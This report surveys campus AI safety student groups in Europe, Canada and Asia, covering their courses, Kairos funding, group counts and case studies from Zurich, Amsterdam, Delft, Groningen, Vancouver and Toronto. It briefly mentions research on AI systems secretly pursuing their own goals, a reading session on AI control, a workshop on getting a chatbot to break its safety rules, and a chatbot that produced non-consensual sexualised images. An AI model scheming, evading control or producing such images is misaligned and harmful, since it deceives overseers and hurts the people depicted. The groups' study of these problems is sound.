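# University AI safety student groups in Europe, Canada, Asia and Australia

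## What campus AI safety groups do, who pays for them and how many there are

A campus AI safety group is a club in which students or doctoral researchers teach others at their university, or at a few nearby universities, about AI safety and help them pursue careers in it. AI safety here means research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The organisers are usually unpaid, and most groups change leaders every year. People in the field call this work field-building, which means recruiting and training newcomers rather than doing the research itself.

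City groups do much the same as student groups, but for anyone in the city. National organisations, such as the Dutch Network for AI Safety and Safe AI Germany, connect people across a country. A group's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a student group or a city group. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory on the website AISafety.com, lists "AI Safety Gothenburg" as a student group at Chalmers University of Technology and "AI Safety Melbourne" as open to anyone in Melbourne with an interest. Some groups fall between the two types. Zurich AI Safety describes its members as students, researchers and professionals at the technical university ETH Zurich.

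### The usual programmes

Most groups start people on an introductory course, often called a "fellowship" although it is unpaid. The standard version lasts eight weeks and takes about 32 hours in total. Each week, four to six participants meet a facilitator for an hour and a half, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises at home. Many syllabuses are based on AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that the researcher Richard Ngo first put together in January 2021 and that the training organisation BlueDot Impact later developed.

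A small group can use AI Safety Collab, a shared course for local groups, instead of building all of this itself. Its August to October 2025 round offered ready-made materials, facilitator training and a choice between a technical and a governance track. The course ran for eight weeks, with an optional four-week project at the end. In earlier rounds, 63% of participants finished. The home reading is one weak spot. At a workshop, organisers voted nine to two in favour of having participants do the readings during the session.

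People who finish the course can usually join a paper reading group, which has no end date. Members only have to read the paper and attend the meeting. The group at National Taiwan University meets every two weeks.

The upskilling course is a much bigger commitment. It consists of practical machine-learning exercises for people who want to do technical safety research, often taken from the curriculum of ARENA, a training programme that originally takes several weeks full time. Students have to fit the course around lectures, and organisers disagree about whether the format suits a campus. At the same workshop, organisers voted 5 to 3.5 against the view that such bootcamps demand too much of students to be worth running (one person apparently split their vote). They agreed more on the timetable, preferring a few long, intense sessions to short weekly ones by 6 to 2. The course also needs an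 organiser who can debug other people's code, which rules it out for some groups.

In a hackathon, small teams usually spend a weekend trying to produce a first result on a safety problem. The nonprofit Apart Research runs them regularly, and student groups at Delft, McGill and Queensland hold their own.

Supervised projects come last, and many groups send their members elsewhere for them. Campus groups that tried to run their own research have had mixed results at best, mainly because they lacked experienced mentors. The largest outside option is SPAR, a part-time, remote programme that pairs students and early-career people with researchers for three months, according to Kairos, the US nonprofit that runs it. SPAR is open to students in any country, but it has become hard to get into. Kairos (2026) counted 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected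 to accept well over 500 people.

### Out of effective altruism

Many of these groups began inside effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. In 2022 EA had more than eighty university groups, but only about sixteen groups anywhere ran a substantial AI safety programme, and most of those were EA groups that also ran an AI safety course. The only one outside the US and Britain was at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. By November of that year, about thirty groups ran such programmes.

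Organisers separated AI safety groups from effective altruism (EA) clubs partly for marketing reasons. The name "effective altruism" does not suggest computers to a computer science student, so a student curious about AI might avoid an EA club, and one interested in EA might avoid an AI club. Some organisers also worried that EA's reputation would affect how people saw their AI safety group. Others pointed out that the two clubs often share organisers and that EA gives members a motive to do the work. Organisers voted nine to three and a half against letting an AI safety group co-host its socials with the campus EA club.

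Outside the United States, AI safety groups have not fully separated from effective altruism (EA) groups. The directory still lists the group at EPFL in Lausanne as a working group under EA Lausanne, and the Queensland AI Safety Initiative as a project of the EA group at the University of Queensland. However, the two kinds of group now have separate funders. Kairos funds only groups that focus on AI safety or policy, and refers EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has its own group funding and organiser support.

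### The money

Before 2025 the groups' main funder was Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its University Organizer Fellowship paid organisers, whether or not they were students, for their time and covered expenses such as food and supplies. The fellowship was open to groups concerned with any global catastrophic risk, including AI.

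On 22 July 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Open Philanthropy was handing this role to Kairos. Kairos had started in mid-2024 and already ran a mentoring scheme for organisers, the Fieldbuilder Support Program. The Pathfinder Fellowship combined this mentoring with funding.

Each organiser who wants to join Kairos' Pathfinder Fellowship applies individually, with written answers and a short recording. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* estimates that the application takes about an hour. In Canada, Toronto's application succeeded but Waterloo's failed. Each accepted group receives an initial $500. The organiser then drafts a budget for the term with a mentor, usually someone who has run a university group for at least a year, and Kairos funds the group based on that budget. In the 2025 round, organisers and mentors had three weekly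 hour-long calls and then spoke monthly or bimonthly, according to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*.

For most groups, the money does not pass through the organiser's bank account. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US public charity, acts as fiscal sponsor. The group operates under BERI's legal status, and the organiser gets a payment card with a spending cap. Kairos gave speed, simpler taxes and easier tracking as the reasons for this arrangement. The simpler taxes probably help student organisers a good deal, since they would otherwise have to explain a foreign grant to the tax office.

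Organisers who don't need a mentor can apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant instead, at any time of year. Only selected graduate students can now get a stipend, while the old fellowship's terms allowed pay for a wider range of organisers. But Kairos promised to fund groups at about the levels they would have received from Open Philanthropy.

Funding has since grown a great deal. By autumn 2025 Kairos had given groups more than $1.4 million. In 2026 it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for all its programmes over two years. Kairos' *Head of Groups*, a job advertisement from that September, put the funding for campus groups at $9.5 million over two years. Divided equally among a hundred groups, that would be $47,500 a year each, though the actual split is unlikely to be even. Kairos is also considering full-time organisers for "key regions", which it does not name, and residencies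 where organisers can learn from other groups.

### Does it work differently outside the United States?

On paper, a group's location hardly affects the support it can get. Topaz wrote in a call for applications that "Fellows can be based anywhere in the world". Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* divides groups by legal status. A group with its own legal entity receives a grant, and any other group gets a fiscal sponsor and a payment card. Recognition as an official university club does not count as a legal entity. A Dutch or German group registered as an association would therefore receive a grant, while an unregistered club in Singapore would get the same card as one in Ohio.

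The application form still reflects the scheme's American origins in small ways. Applicants must convert their budget into US dollars, and the form is organised around fall and spring semesters, with a workaround for universities that have neither. Kairos also asks which languages an organiser speaks so that it can look for a mentor who shares one. The larger difference is in access to in-person support rather than funding, because Kairos holds its OASIS workshops for leading organisers in the San Francisco Bay Area, far from organisers in cities such as Brisbane.

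Recruitment of new founders has focused more openly on the United States. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, launched in 2026 to find students who could start a group at a strong university that lacks one. Its leaders, Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, both founded American campus groups. They search social media and online communities for candidates, hold a short introductory call with them, and then help them find co-founders, build a website and apply to Pathfinder. All 36 universities on their priority list are in the United States, and they argue that the initiative is needed because only 37 of the top 100 US universities have a group.

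When a reader asked whether the project was US only, the organisers replied that they had initially focused on the US because of their limited capacity, their experience of American campuses and the country's influence. They said things were "trending towards us expanding operations globally", and that they would already take leads from abroad and at least connect those people to someone who could help.

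### How many groups there are

Kairos reported about 50 groups in its network in early 2025 and nearly 100 that autumn. Its September 2026 job advertisement gave the same figure of nearly 100, so either growth had levelled off or Kairos had not updated the number.

The most exact figure is for autumn 2025, when Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. Those 51 universities are about half the number of groups Kairos claimed to support at the time, so other groups must have been outside the fellowship. Some of these may have been on Support Grants. By 2026 Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, but several organisers can come from one group. At the autumn 2025 ratio of fellows to universities, 100 organisers would mean just under 80 universities.

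Kairos did not name the eleven countries, and its later totals do not include a country count. The United States and the United Kingdom are almost certainly among the eleven, which would leave nine elsewhere.

The AISafety.com directory is the better source for geography. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* describes a schedule of regular sweeps to keep such lists current and an interactive map of over 100 in-person communities. The list below the map isn't sorted by region, and it mixes campus groups with city groups, co-working spaces and chat servers. A hand count of the 30 March 2026 version found 29 groups in Europe, Canada, Asia and Australia whose descriptions tie them to a particular university.

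| Region | Campus groups | Of these, inactive | Where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe without the UK | 17 | 2 | Netherlands 7, Germany 3, Sweden 2, Switzerland 2, Italy 1, Norway 1, Spain 1 |
| Canada | 5 | 1 | British Columbia 2, Ontario 2, Quebec 1 |
| Asia | 6 | 0 | India 2, Hong Kong 1, Singapore 1, Taiwan 1, Vietnam 1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 1 | 0 | Queensland 1 |

These numbers are uncertain. They exclude the groups in Eindhoven, Maastricht and Würzburg, whose descriptions mention no university, but include the one at Victoria in British Columbia, although AI safety is only part of what it does. An undated copy of *In-person AI safety communities* lists two more student groups, at the University of Melbourne and the Sorbonne. Even American counts depend on how a group is defined. The Seeding Initiative lists the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern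 California as having no group, while the directory lists a "semi-active" one at each.

Still, the table covers thirteen countries and Hong Kong, before one adds the student groups that the directory has in Latin America and Nigeria. Pathfinder had fellows in eleven countries, the American and British ones included. The two counts are half a year apart, but it seems safe to say that a fair number of groups outside the US and the UK were running without a Pathfinder fellow. (The Netherlands, with the most entries, also has a head count of its own.)

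### Is it worth paying for?

The evidence that funders and organisers cite most often is a 2023 survey that asked people working on catastrophic risks to name, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their current career path. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the funding team behind many of these programmes, reports that 82 of 329 respondents (25%) named a university group, more than named anything else. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came second with 20%.

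This is decent evidence that university groups matter to people who end up in the field, but weaker evidence that AI safety groups in particular do. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when hardly any AI safety groups existed, so most of those 82 people were presumably thinking of an EA group. It also reached only people who had ended up in the work, so it doesn't show how many members of the same clubs did something else.

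Kairos more recently identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after going through its programmes. An AI agent searched for what past participants were doing now, and staff checked each match by hand and counted only jobs at employers they considered committed to the mission. Kairos calls the figure conservative, which is probably true of it as a count of jobs. But it covers all of Kairos's programmes, including SPAR, with no separate figure for campus groups or for any country. It is harder to establish whether these people would have found such jobs anyway. Kairos believes its programmes deserve most of the credit for a large fraction of them, citing surveys before and after each programme and the many participants who had dealt with no other organisation in the field.

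One commenter on the $50 million announcement asked how Kairos would make sure that the people it trains don't help AI companies move faster. The commenter argued that if a lack of safety work is holding the companies back, more of it may let them build more capable systems sooner. An organiser of a university group answered that safety is more neglected than capabilities, so accidentally training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worth it, and that Kairos's real ratio is much better than that. The commenter was not persuaded, and asked whether a programme that trains equal numbers of both would slow AI down or speed it up if progress at its current speed needs nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. The commenter thought a good answer would be a robust programme that encourages people to leave if they think they are making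 things worse.

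## Europe: head counts, event pages and campus press

The best-documented campus groups on the European continent are in Zurich and the Netherlands. Most of the available records are head counts: sign-ups on event pages, course completions that organisers reported to one another, and a membership figure that a founder gave to a university newspaper. Information about what participants did next is much harder to find.

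### Zurich

Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) started as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment and began adding talks, socials and courses in 2022. That history comes from *Zurich AI Safety is hiring a Director*, a job advertisement from early 2026, which does not name a founder. Seven volunteers were running the group at the time.

An undated event page, *AI Safety Intro Evening*, shows how the group recruited on campus. The hosts, who called themselves "a group of students", invited people to a 90-minute event in the main building of ETH Zurich. It covered the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can) and the group's introductory course, which then lasted six weeks. The page lists 53 people as having attended. The real number may have been lower, because Luma, the platform that hosts these pages, seems to relabel everyone listed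 as "going" as "went" once the event is over.

Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) recommends some machine learning experience for its *Paper Reading Group* and suggests that newcomers check themselves against the syllabus of an alignment course, although reading the week's paper in advance is optional. The page lists 23 people for a session on a paper by the safety organisation Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. A co-author presented the paper. A spring 2026 session on Anthropic's risk report for its model Claude Mythos Preview had 16 people. ZAIS also runs an open meetup, *AI Futures Unplugged*, which has no agenda and requires no preparation. It takes place at PEAKS, a co-working space that also houses EA Switzerland, the national effective altruism organisation.

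On 27 September 2025 the volunteers ran a much larger event, the Zurich AI Safety Day, together with BlueDot Impact and with funding from Open Philanthropy. More than 350 people applied and more than 200 came. In *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day*, one of the organisers recalls that the grant came through only a month before the event. They could prepare anyway because they had a recognised student organisation at ETH. Official recognition by a university makes no difference to how Kairos pays a group, but here it let the organisers arrange the venue before they had any money, and mostly for free.

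The organisers called it an AI safety conference rather than an effective altruism one, hoping to attract people who already worked with AI. Early-career professionals were the largest group by career stage, at 25.5% of participants, so it wasn't really a student event. Of those present, 36.5% were new to the field. The organisers also invited journalists and politicians, but none took part.

The feedback was very good, with an average rating of 4.63 out of 5. The organisers also reported that 80% of attendees had decided on concrete next steps, but that means about 68 of the 85 people who filled in the survey. The response rate was 34%, so about 250 people could have answered. If none of the non-respondents had decided on next steps, the share would fall to about 27%. These were also only decisions made in the week after the conference, and nobody seems to have published a follow-up of who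 changed jobs or started a project.

ZAIS was meanwhile trying to stop depending on volunteers. When Marcel Steimke and others first looked for a director in 2025, the group had no money for the post and was applying for funding with EA Switzerland. By early 2026 it had funding for 14 months of full-time work, starting in May, at a gross salary of 75,000 Swiss francs a year. The director's main job would be to give one-to-one career advice to students at ETH and the University of Zurich and to experienced staff at companies such as Google and IBM. In the advertisement, the group also asked for someone to "hold volunteers accountable" for following through, which suggests that follow-through had been a problem. Swiss work permit rules limited the search to Swiss, EU and EFTA citizens and people who already had a permit.

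The group's 2026 calendar included a weekend retreat in July and a second, longer conference. In *Save the date*, Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann (2026) announced the Swiss AI Safety Days for 7 and 8 November at ETH and aimed for more than 300 participants and 30 organisations. They promised a longer planning period than in 2025.

ZAIS has a paid director and a programme for mid-career engineers, and is turning into a city group, or perhaps a national one. Students in and around Lausanne have a smaller, newer option in Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Safety Reading Group*, which began meeting every other Wednesday in March 2026. The page for one session lists seven people.

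The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) was a project of EA Switzerland and was never a student club. It ran a summer fellowship and received $286,500 in grants in 2023. It moved to London in 2024 and is now called Pivotal Research. Its research fellows have included at least one founder of a campus group, Jan Wehner of Delft.

### Amsterdam

Leonard Bereska and several other doctoral students at the University of Amsterdam founded the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam (AISA) in September 2023. *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary* (Stoop, 2024), an interview with Bereska in the university newspaper Folia, is the fullest account. Bereska said the "wake-up call" was the rapid progress of language models and an open letter about the dangers signed by some of the university's researchers.

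The Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative (AISA) had academic backing early on. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, sponsored a panel discussion the group held in 2023 (Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative, 2023). Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research at the time, gave the keynote.

The founders' difficulty was that AI students had hardly heard of the subject, because it wasn't in their courses. Bereska asked lecturers one by one whether they could make room for it. Some agreed, and Bereska was surprised by how open they were. Over the first year AISA grew from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral students, which Bereska put down to the courses and word of mouth. Bereska had expected mostly researchers and was surprised by the number of students.

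All of this is one founder's account, given on the group's first anniversary. Stoop doesn't name the courses or report how much time they spent on safety, and "a group of 60" could mean 60 regular attendees or 60 people in a group chat. Still, getting safety into existing courses is the most unusual thing any of these groups did, and it reaches students who would never join a club.

Bereska no longer leads the group. As of June 2026, AI Safety Amsterdam's *About us* page lists Andreea Ioana Chivu as director for operations, Julia Belloni as co-director for research and Ana Paula Castillo as co-director for communication. Belloni is a master's student in AI, and Castillo has a background in marketing and behavioural science. The group runs a technical course and a governance course, both based on BlueDot's curriculum, as well as talks, hackathons and a weekly lunch. The University of Amsterdam's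 *Local AI Initiatives* page lists the group among the university's seminars and meetups.

In 2024 Bereska hoped to pair students with experienced researchers. AI Safety Amsterdam's *Research Hub* now tries to do this by matching students with doctoral students, professors and people in industry who are willing to supervise them. It listed one supervisor, Leon Eshuijs, and one project, still in progress, on mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internal parts of a neural network do).

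### Delft

Jan Wehner told the campus publication Delta that the Delft AI Safety Initiative (DAISI) was about four months old. The interview, *Humans of TU Delft*, appeared about a week after the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so the group must have started around the end of 2022.

Wehner was then in the second year of a master's in computer science and ran DAISI with four others. Three of the five were master's students and two bachelor's. In those four months they had started a second round of the introductory course, held two hackathons and set up weekly "deep dives" into a single topic. At one hackathon, teams had to design and build a test of whether an AI system is safe. Wehner estimated that 20 to 30 people were actively involved.

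Wehner is one of the few people in these records whose later career is public. After founding DAISI, according to IAPS's *Jan Wehner*, Wehner went on to the Pivotal fellowship, doctoral research on language model safety at the German research centre CISPA, and a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Wehner now works on security at IAPS, a policy institute. Funders hope for careers like this, but founders are the members most likely to have entered the field anyway.

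Patrik Bartak, who also helped coordinate the Delft group and facilitated its courses, was an adviser to the Amsterdam group as of June 2026. Their successors are harder to identify, because the Delft AI Safety Initiative describes its programmes and hackathons on the EA Forum, a discussion site, without naming an organiser.

### The count of November 2023

In autumn 2023 the Dutch groups began meeting in a national coordination forum. To prepare, its organisers asked each group how many people had finished the introductory course and how many had come to a hackathon. HenningB and Herbert (2023) published the answers on 21 November in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*.

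| Group | Completed the course | Attended hackathons |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

These figures are old, but few countries have anything like them. Delft accounted for three quarters of the hackathon attendances and Utrecht for none, even though Utrecht had more course graduates than Amsterdam. Hackathons probably depended on whether a group had someone who liked organising them.

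The figures leave out Eindhoven, where students also ran the course and hosted Apart Research hackathons. They also don't show how many people dropped out of a course. AI Safety Collab's completion rate was 63% in earlier rounds, and *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* gives 54% for more recent ones. If the Dutch courses had similar rates, between 260 and 300 people started one. The hackathon column may count some people twice.

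The groups in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and Groningen held a virtual talk and question session with OpenAI researchers for over 1,500 people, with Jelle Donders as lead organiser. That is about nine times the number of graduates from all the courses together, but an OpenAI event would attract many students with no interest in safety. The Dutch groups' shared WhatsApp community, which dated from a retreat in 2022, had 115 members.

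### Why the working groups stopped

Each group sent one or two people to the forum. The national campaign groups PauseAI and Existential Risk Observatory also attended, as did the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS). Courses were filling up, so the groups worried less about recruitment than about what graduates could do next. Graduates had few practical projects to join, few jobs to apply for and hardly any senior academics to supervise them. The groups also complained that they didn't share opportunities with each other and that most of them relied on volunteers with little time.

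They voted for three objectives and gave each a deadline. They planned to have a strategy for approaching established academics by the end of March 2024. By the end of June, they planned to try three activities for course graduates, such as a mentorship programme, and to hold a national event for at least 200 people. Small working groups were supposed to do the work.

After the second meeting it became clear that the members had no time for working groups, and HenningB and Herbert expected that the forum would "probably stick to simply sharing information". The shortage of organisers' time, one of the problems on the list, had ended the plan to solve the others. The plan probably could not have worked without paying someone, and HenningB and Herbert were looking for extra capacity to run things.

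### From Groningen to a national organisation

Groningen has the clearest record of what happened afterwards. *Courses*, a 2024 web page by the AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG), counts over 40 students in two years of the old introductory course, which fits the forum's count of 40. For the 2024–25 academic year, the group switched to "AI Safety, Ethics, and Society", a course from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety. According to AISIG, the old curriculum was mostly about losing control of AI, and the new one also covers malicious use, accidents and society's growing dependence on the technology. The group teaches the course in two versions because its participants are mainly technical students and law students. Both versions involve two to four hours of reading and two hours of discussion a week.

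Alexander Müller, a master's student in AI at Groningen, now counts more than 100 students in at least nine cohorts. On an earlier *About Me* page, Müller described co-directing the Groningen group and pushing for a national organisation. That organisation now exists as Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN), which Müller directs as of 2026. Groningen is the founding chapter, and the others are in Utrecht and Amsterdam. SAIN has partly filled the gap after the course, with four experienced supervisors for student research and papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences. It has also worked with a Dutch municipality, Westerkwartier, on rules for its use of AI.

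Müller counts the Amsterdam group as part of SAIN, but the group's own *About us* page gives only its affiliation with the university, so its status is a little unclear. In September 2026, SAIN Utrecht invited beginners to its *AI Safety Workshop* to spend an afternoon getting a chatbot to break its own safety rules. The event listing shows three attendees, though others may have signed up elsewhere. The Utrecht chapter also offers three courses, which cover an introduction, governance and technical material.

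A second national effort came from the forum's side in 2025, when *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director* called for someone to start a Dutch organisation with help from ENAIS. James Herbert, co-author of the forum report, signed it as co-director of EA Netherlands, and Donders signed as founder of the Eindhoven group. The Dutch Network for AI Safety later held its launch at BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, which EA Netherlands co-hosted and which had 37 people on its list. Müller names the network as a partner of SAIN, so the two seem to be on good terms.

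Less information is available about the Eindhoven AI Safety Team and the Tilburg AI Safety Initiative. Their descriptions on the EA Forum are worded almost identically, except that the Tilburg group adds that it focuses mainly on AI governance.

### Help from outside the campus

ENAIS tries to solve the Dutch groups' problem for the whole continent. European researchers and field-builders founded it in 2023 because groups in different countries had so little to do with each other, according to *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)*. By that November it had money for part-time salaries. In 2025 its director, Gergő Gáspár, left to run EA UK and joined the ENAIS board. *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director* (gergo and ENAIS, 2025) advertised the vacancy as part-time.

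Its main programme is AI Safety Collab, which takes over the work that volunteers have least time for, such as handling applications and scheduling. The January to March 2026 round had an orientation week and four weeks of discussion, making it much shorter than the previous autumn's. A local organiser still has to find the participants. The course helps small groups exist, but it stops at the same point as the Dutch courses did, and the groups still need supervisors and projects for the people who finish.

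Germany got its own national organisation in January 2026. It runs an incubator programme and events and offers professional support. *Safe AI Germany (SAIGE)*, its introductory post, reports that the director was paying for all of this personally and includes a request for funding leads.

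## Canada: founders' accounts, a before-and-after survey and a grant application

Canada has fewer campus groups than the Netherlands, but the founders of one Canadian group surveyed students about their career plans at the start and end of a course and published the answers. No European group seems to have done this. Most of what is known about the other Canadian groups also comes from the people who run them.

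### Vancouver

Lucy and Josh describe in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* how they founded UBC AI Safety at the University of British Columbia (UBC). In May 2024, shortly before their final undergraduate year, they went to the Global Challenges Project, a three-day workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area. There they met organisers of AI safety groups from other universities, and they left thinking they could start one too. UBC has over 60,000 students and a strong computer science department, but they knew of no AI safety community on campus or in the city.

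Before term they took part in Kairos's mentoring scheme for organisers. They looked for colleagues at events, in chat channels and at the campus EA club. They soon had a team of four, although most of the people they asked couldn't suggest anyone else. More than 50 people came to the launch event. Three offered to help, and two of those were core organisers by the end of the year.

The founders had hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety. By the end of the first year they had a leadership team of 12, about 50 participants in their programmes and more than 150 people on Slack. The introductory course received 58 applications for 32 places in the first term and another 26 applications in the second. The upskilling course received 26 applications for 15 places.

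These numbers are fairly credible. The second-term introductory course had two groups of perhaps six to eight people, which brings the total to about 60 places. That is consistent with 50 participants if some people took two courses. The event page for UBC AI Safety's October 2024 social, which Josh Thorsteinson hosted with three others, lists 60 people as "going". Lucy and Josh said their socials drew between 30 and a little over 50 people, so they don't seem to have reported sign-ups as attendance.

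Each week, the introductory course had an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion, with no homework. The group also gave participants dinner, which cost 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a head. Food took up most of the group's budget, which came from Open Philanthropy. Few UBC clubs can afford free dinners, and Lucy and Josh suspect the meals helped keep people coming. Department newsletters were by far their best way of finding participants. Booths at two club fairs added about 100 names but took a long time and often missed the most promising students.

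They decided against registering as an official UBC club because of the bureaucracy, and then struggled all year to find rooms. They had heard that American groups face a lot of tax paperwork, but as a Canadian group they had hardly any.

### Did the course change anyone's plans?

Josh had started the group partly because he thought students give so little thought to their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many of them. The survey counts against this. After the first and last sessions of the first-term course, participants anonymously rated their agreement with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

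| | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 22 | 3.41 | 3.5 |
| Last session | 16 | 3.69 | 3.5 |

The rise of 0.28 is small, equivalent to four or five of the 16 people moving up one step. Half of those who answered at the first session had already chosen 4 or 5, so many participants were leaning towards such a career before the course began.

Even this small rise may not be real, because fewer people answered the second time. The 22 first answers add up to 75 points and the 16 last ones to 59. If all 16 people were among the original 22 and none had changed their minds, the six missing people would account for the other 16 points, about 2.7 each, and their absence would explain the whole rise.

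The medians make that explanation somewhat less plausible. With a median of 3.5, half the answers are 3 or lower and half are 4 or higher, so three of the missing people would have come from each half. The upper three would account for at least 12 of the 16 points, leaving at most 4 for the lower three, so at least two of them must have strongly disagreed at the start. A course with free dinners could well attract a few such people and then lose them, but a mixture of dropouts and small changes of mind also fits the numbers. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can match each person's answers before and after, and Josh forgot to repeat it in the second term.

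Josh already believed when he started that AI had at least a one in ten chance of causing extinction within a decade, and he was confused that participants didn't find the problem as urgent. The explanations in the retrospective are mostly practical. Paid jobs in AI safety are scarce and competitive, and some students are short of money or have families who expect them to find steadier work. UBC had no interested faculty and no alumni with impressive safety jobs, and western Canada had no significant AI safety organisation. Josh also suspects that members didn't believe in the cause strongly enough to study for it unpaid, since the arguments often take months or years to sink in.

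The founders' choice of subject probably also played a part. At the launch, they defined AI safety broadly to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction. Most of the people who joined cared mainly about present-day harms, and a "tug-of-war" over what to discuss followed. A student who wanted to work on biased algorithms had little reason to agree with the sentence in the survey, however good the course was. Lucy and Josh now advise founders who care most about catastrophic risks to start small and establish that focus before expanding.

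Lucy and Josh found it harder to get people to do a project than to come to dinner. They first offered an optional project during the mid-term reading break, and nobody did one. Then they held a small hackathon without mentors in the week before final exams, and two people turned up.

The upskilling course lost few participants over its seven weeks, although other groups had warned the organisers to expect a sharp decline. But it met from five to nine on Thursday evenings, when students were already tired from lectures, and they got only halfway through the opening chapter of the ARENA curriculum. Other groups, which spent eight hours a week instead of four, typically got halfway through the next chapter. Justice, the doctoral student who taught the course, would hold it for a full day at the weekend next time.

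Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group contributed to at least some of these careers. They had aimed for four within two years. They don't name the seven or describe their jobs, and some people who came to the group had already made good progress towards a career in the field. Lucy met one of these people by chance at a dance class. This person already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience, came to the group's events, and later got into MATS (a research training programme) and Anthropic's fellowship.

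The retrospective is more trustworthy about the disappointing results than about careers. Lucy and Josh were leaving and writing for future organisers, so they had little reason to make the group look worse than it was, and the survey results weakened one of Josh's own reasons for starting the group. They could only know who got a job, and why, from people who stayed in touch. They are most certain that organising was their own way into the field. Lucy spent the second term on the Pivotal fellowship in London.

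### After the founders left

Lucy and Josh handed the group over in 2025. Their successors planned to add a project to every course, with project ideas prepared in advance, and to hold monthly dinners with people in Vancouver who work in AI safety. They also wanted to list the skills that programmes such as SPAR require and show students where at UBC they could learn them. It isn't clear how much of this they did, but their event pages show that the group survived the change of leaders. UBC AI Safety's *Fall Launch Social* had 46 people on its list and a later *Term Social* had 42, about as many as in the founders' year.

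A new fortnightly reading group began discussing technical papers in September 2025. UBC AI Safety's *F2025* (2025) lists 15 people at the first session. The sixth session, which Britton Helfert co-hosted, had 10 people and covered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users.

The policy reading group changed more. Under the founders it drew about five people a week, and their attempts to interest faculty mostly failed. The successors advertised it as a meeting of students and faculty. Eleven people are listed for UBC AI Safety's *Shaping & Diffusing AI Norms*, a session on how safety frameworks spread through schools, universities and government. In early 2026 the group discussed *Grok's Failures and Regulating AI-Generated Harm*, about a chatbot that had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. Both sessions dealt with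 present-day problems, so the earlier disagreement may have ended with the policy readers on one side and the technical readers on the other.

### Toronto

Joseph Kostousov, then a second-year economics student, founded the Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative (TAISI) at the start of the 2025–26 academic year. Kostousov told a University of Toronto newsletter about first learning of the problem of AI safety in the last year of high school. EA doesn't come up in the interview. The Pathfinder Fellowship provided the start-up money and put Kostousov in touch with more experienced organisers elsewhere.

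At the time of the interview, TAISI had over 100 students on its Discord server and was preparing two introductory courses, one on governance and one on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). Each course was planned to last eight weeks, with a weekly dinner to discuss three or four papers. The newsletter came out before the courses began, so it has no figures for how many people applied or finished.

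The group's status in autumn 2026 is uncertain. The University of Toronto's club register entry, *Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative (TAISI)*, listed Kostousov as director and Beniamin Vekselman as interim executive as of 28 November 2025. The directory *In-person AI safety communities* rated TAISI "very active" in March 2026. The university's recognition of the group was due to expire on 31 July 2026, and it is unclear whether it was renewed. The best sign that the group continued is that an organiser at Waterloo was discussing a joint meetup with it that summer.

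Students in Toronto also have a place to meet people who already work in the field, which Lucy and Josh lacked in Vancouver. Trajectory Labs, a nonprofit with an office in the city centre, opened in January 2025 with money from Open Philanthropy. In *Announcing Trajectory Labs*, Eberschlag and Mario Gibney, then its executive director, describe free desks for about 30 people, including independent researchers, staff of remote nonprofits and students from undergraduate level upwards.

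Students can benefit from the office without having a desk there. Trajectory Labs' *Toronto AI Aligners* advertises a technical talk every Thursday and a policy talk every Tuesday, free for students and five dollars for most other people. Each evening starts with food and ends with an hour and a half of open discussion. The office also hosts weekend hackathons with Apart Research, and it was still holding events in May 2026, when Trajectory Labs' *The Safety Portfolio* (2026) was part of Toronto Tech Week. Paid staff in Toronto therefore run at least part of the next step that the Dutch groups struggled to offer their graduates, although talks don't replace supervised projects.

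### Waterloo

Kylie Cruz, a second-year computer science student, founded the Waterloo AI Association (WAIA) in January 2026 and launched it publicly on 11 March. The group is based at Wilfrid Laurier University, not the neighbouring University of Waterloo, but is open to students from both universities and from Conestoga College. Cruz described the group's first six months in an application for $2,000 to $5,000 on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund.

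By then WAIA had run five events and had 22 members and eight leaders. If the leaders count as members, they made up more than a third of the group. Cruz had paid all the costs, about $260.

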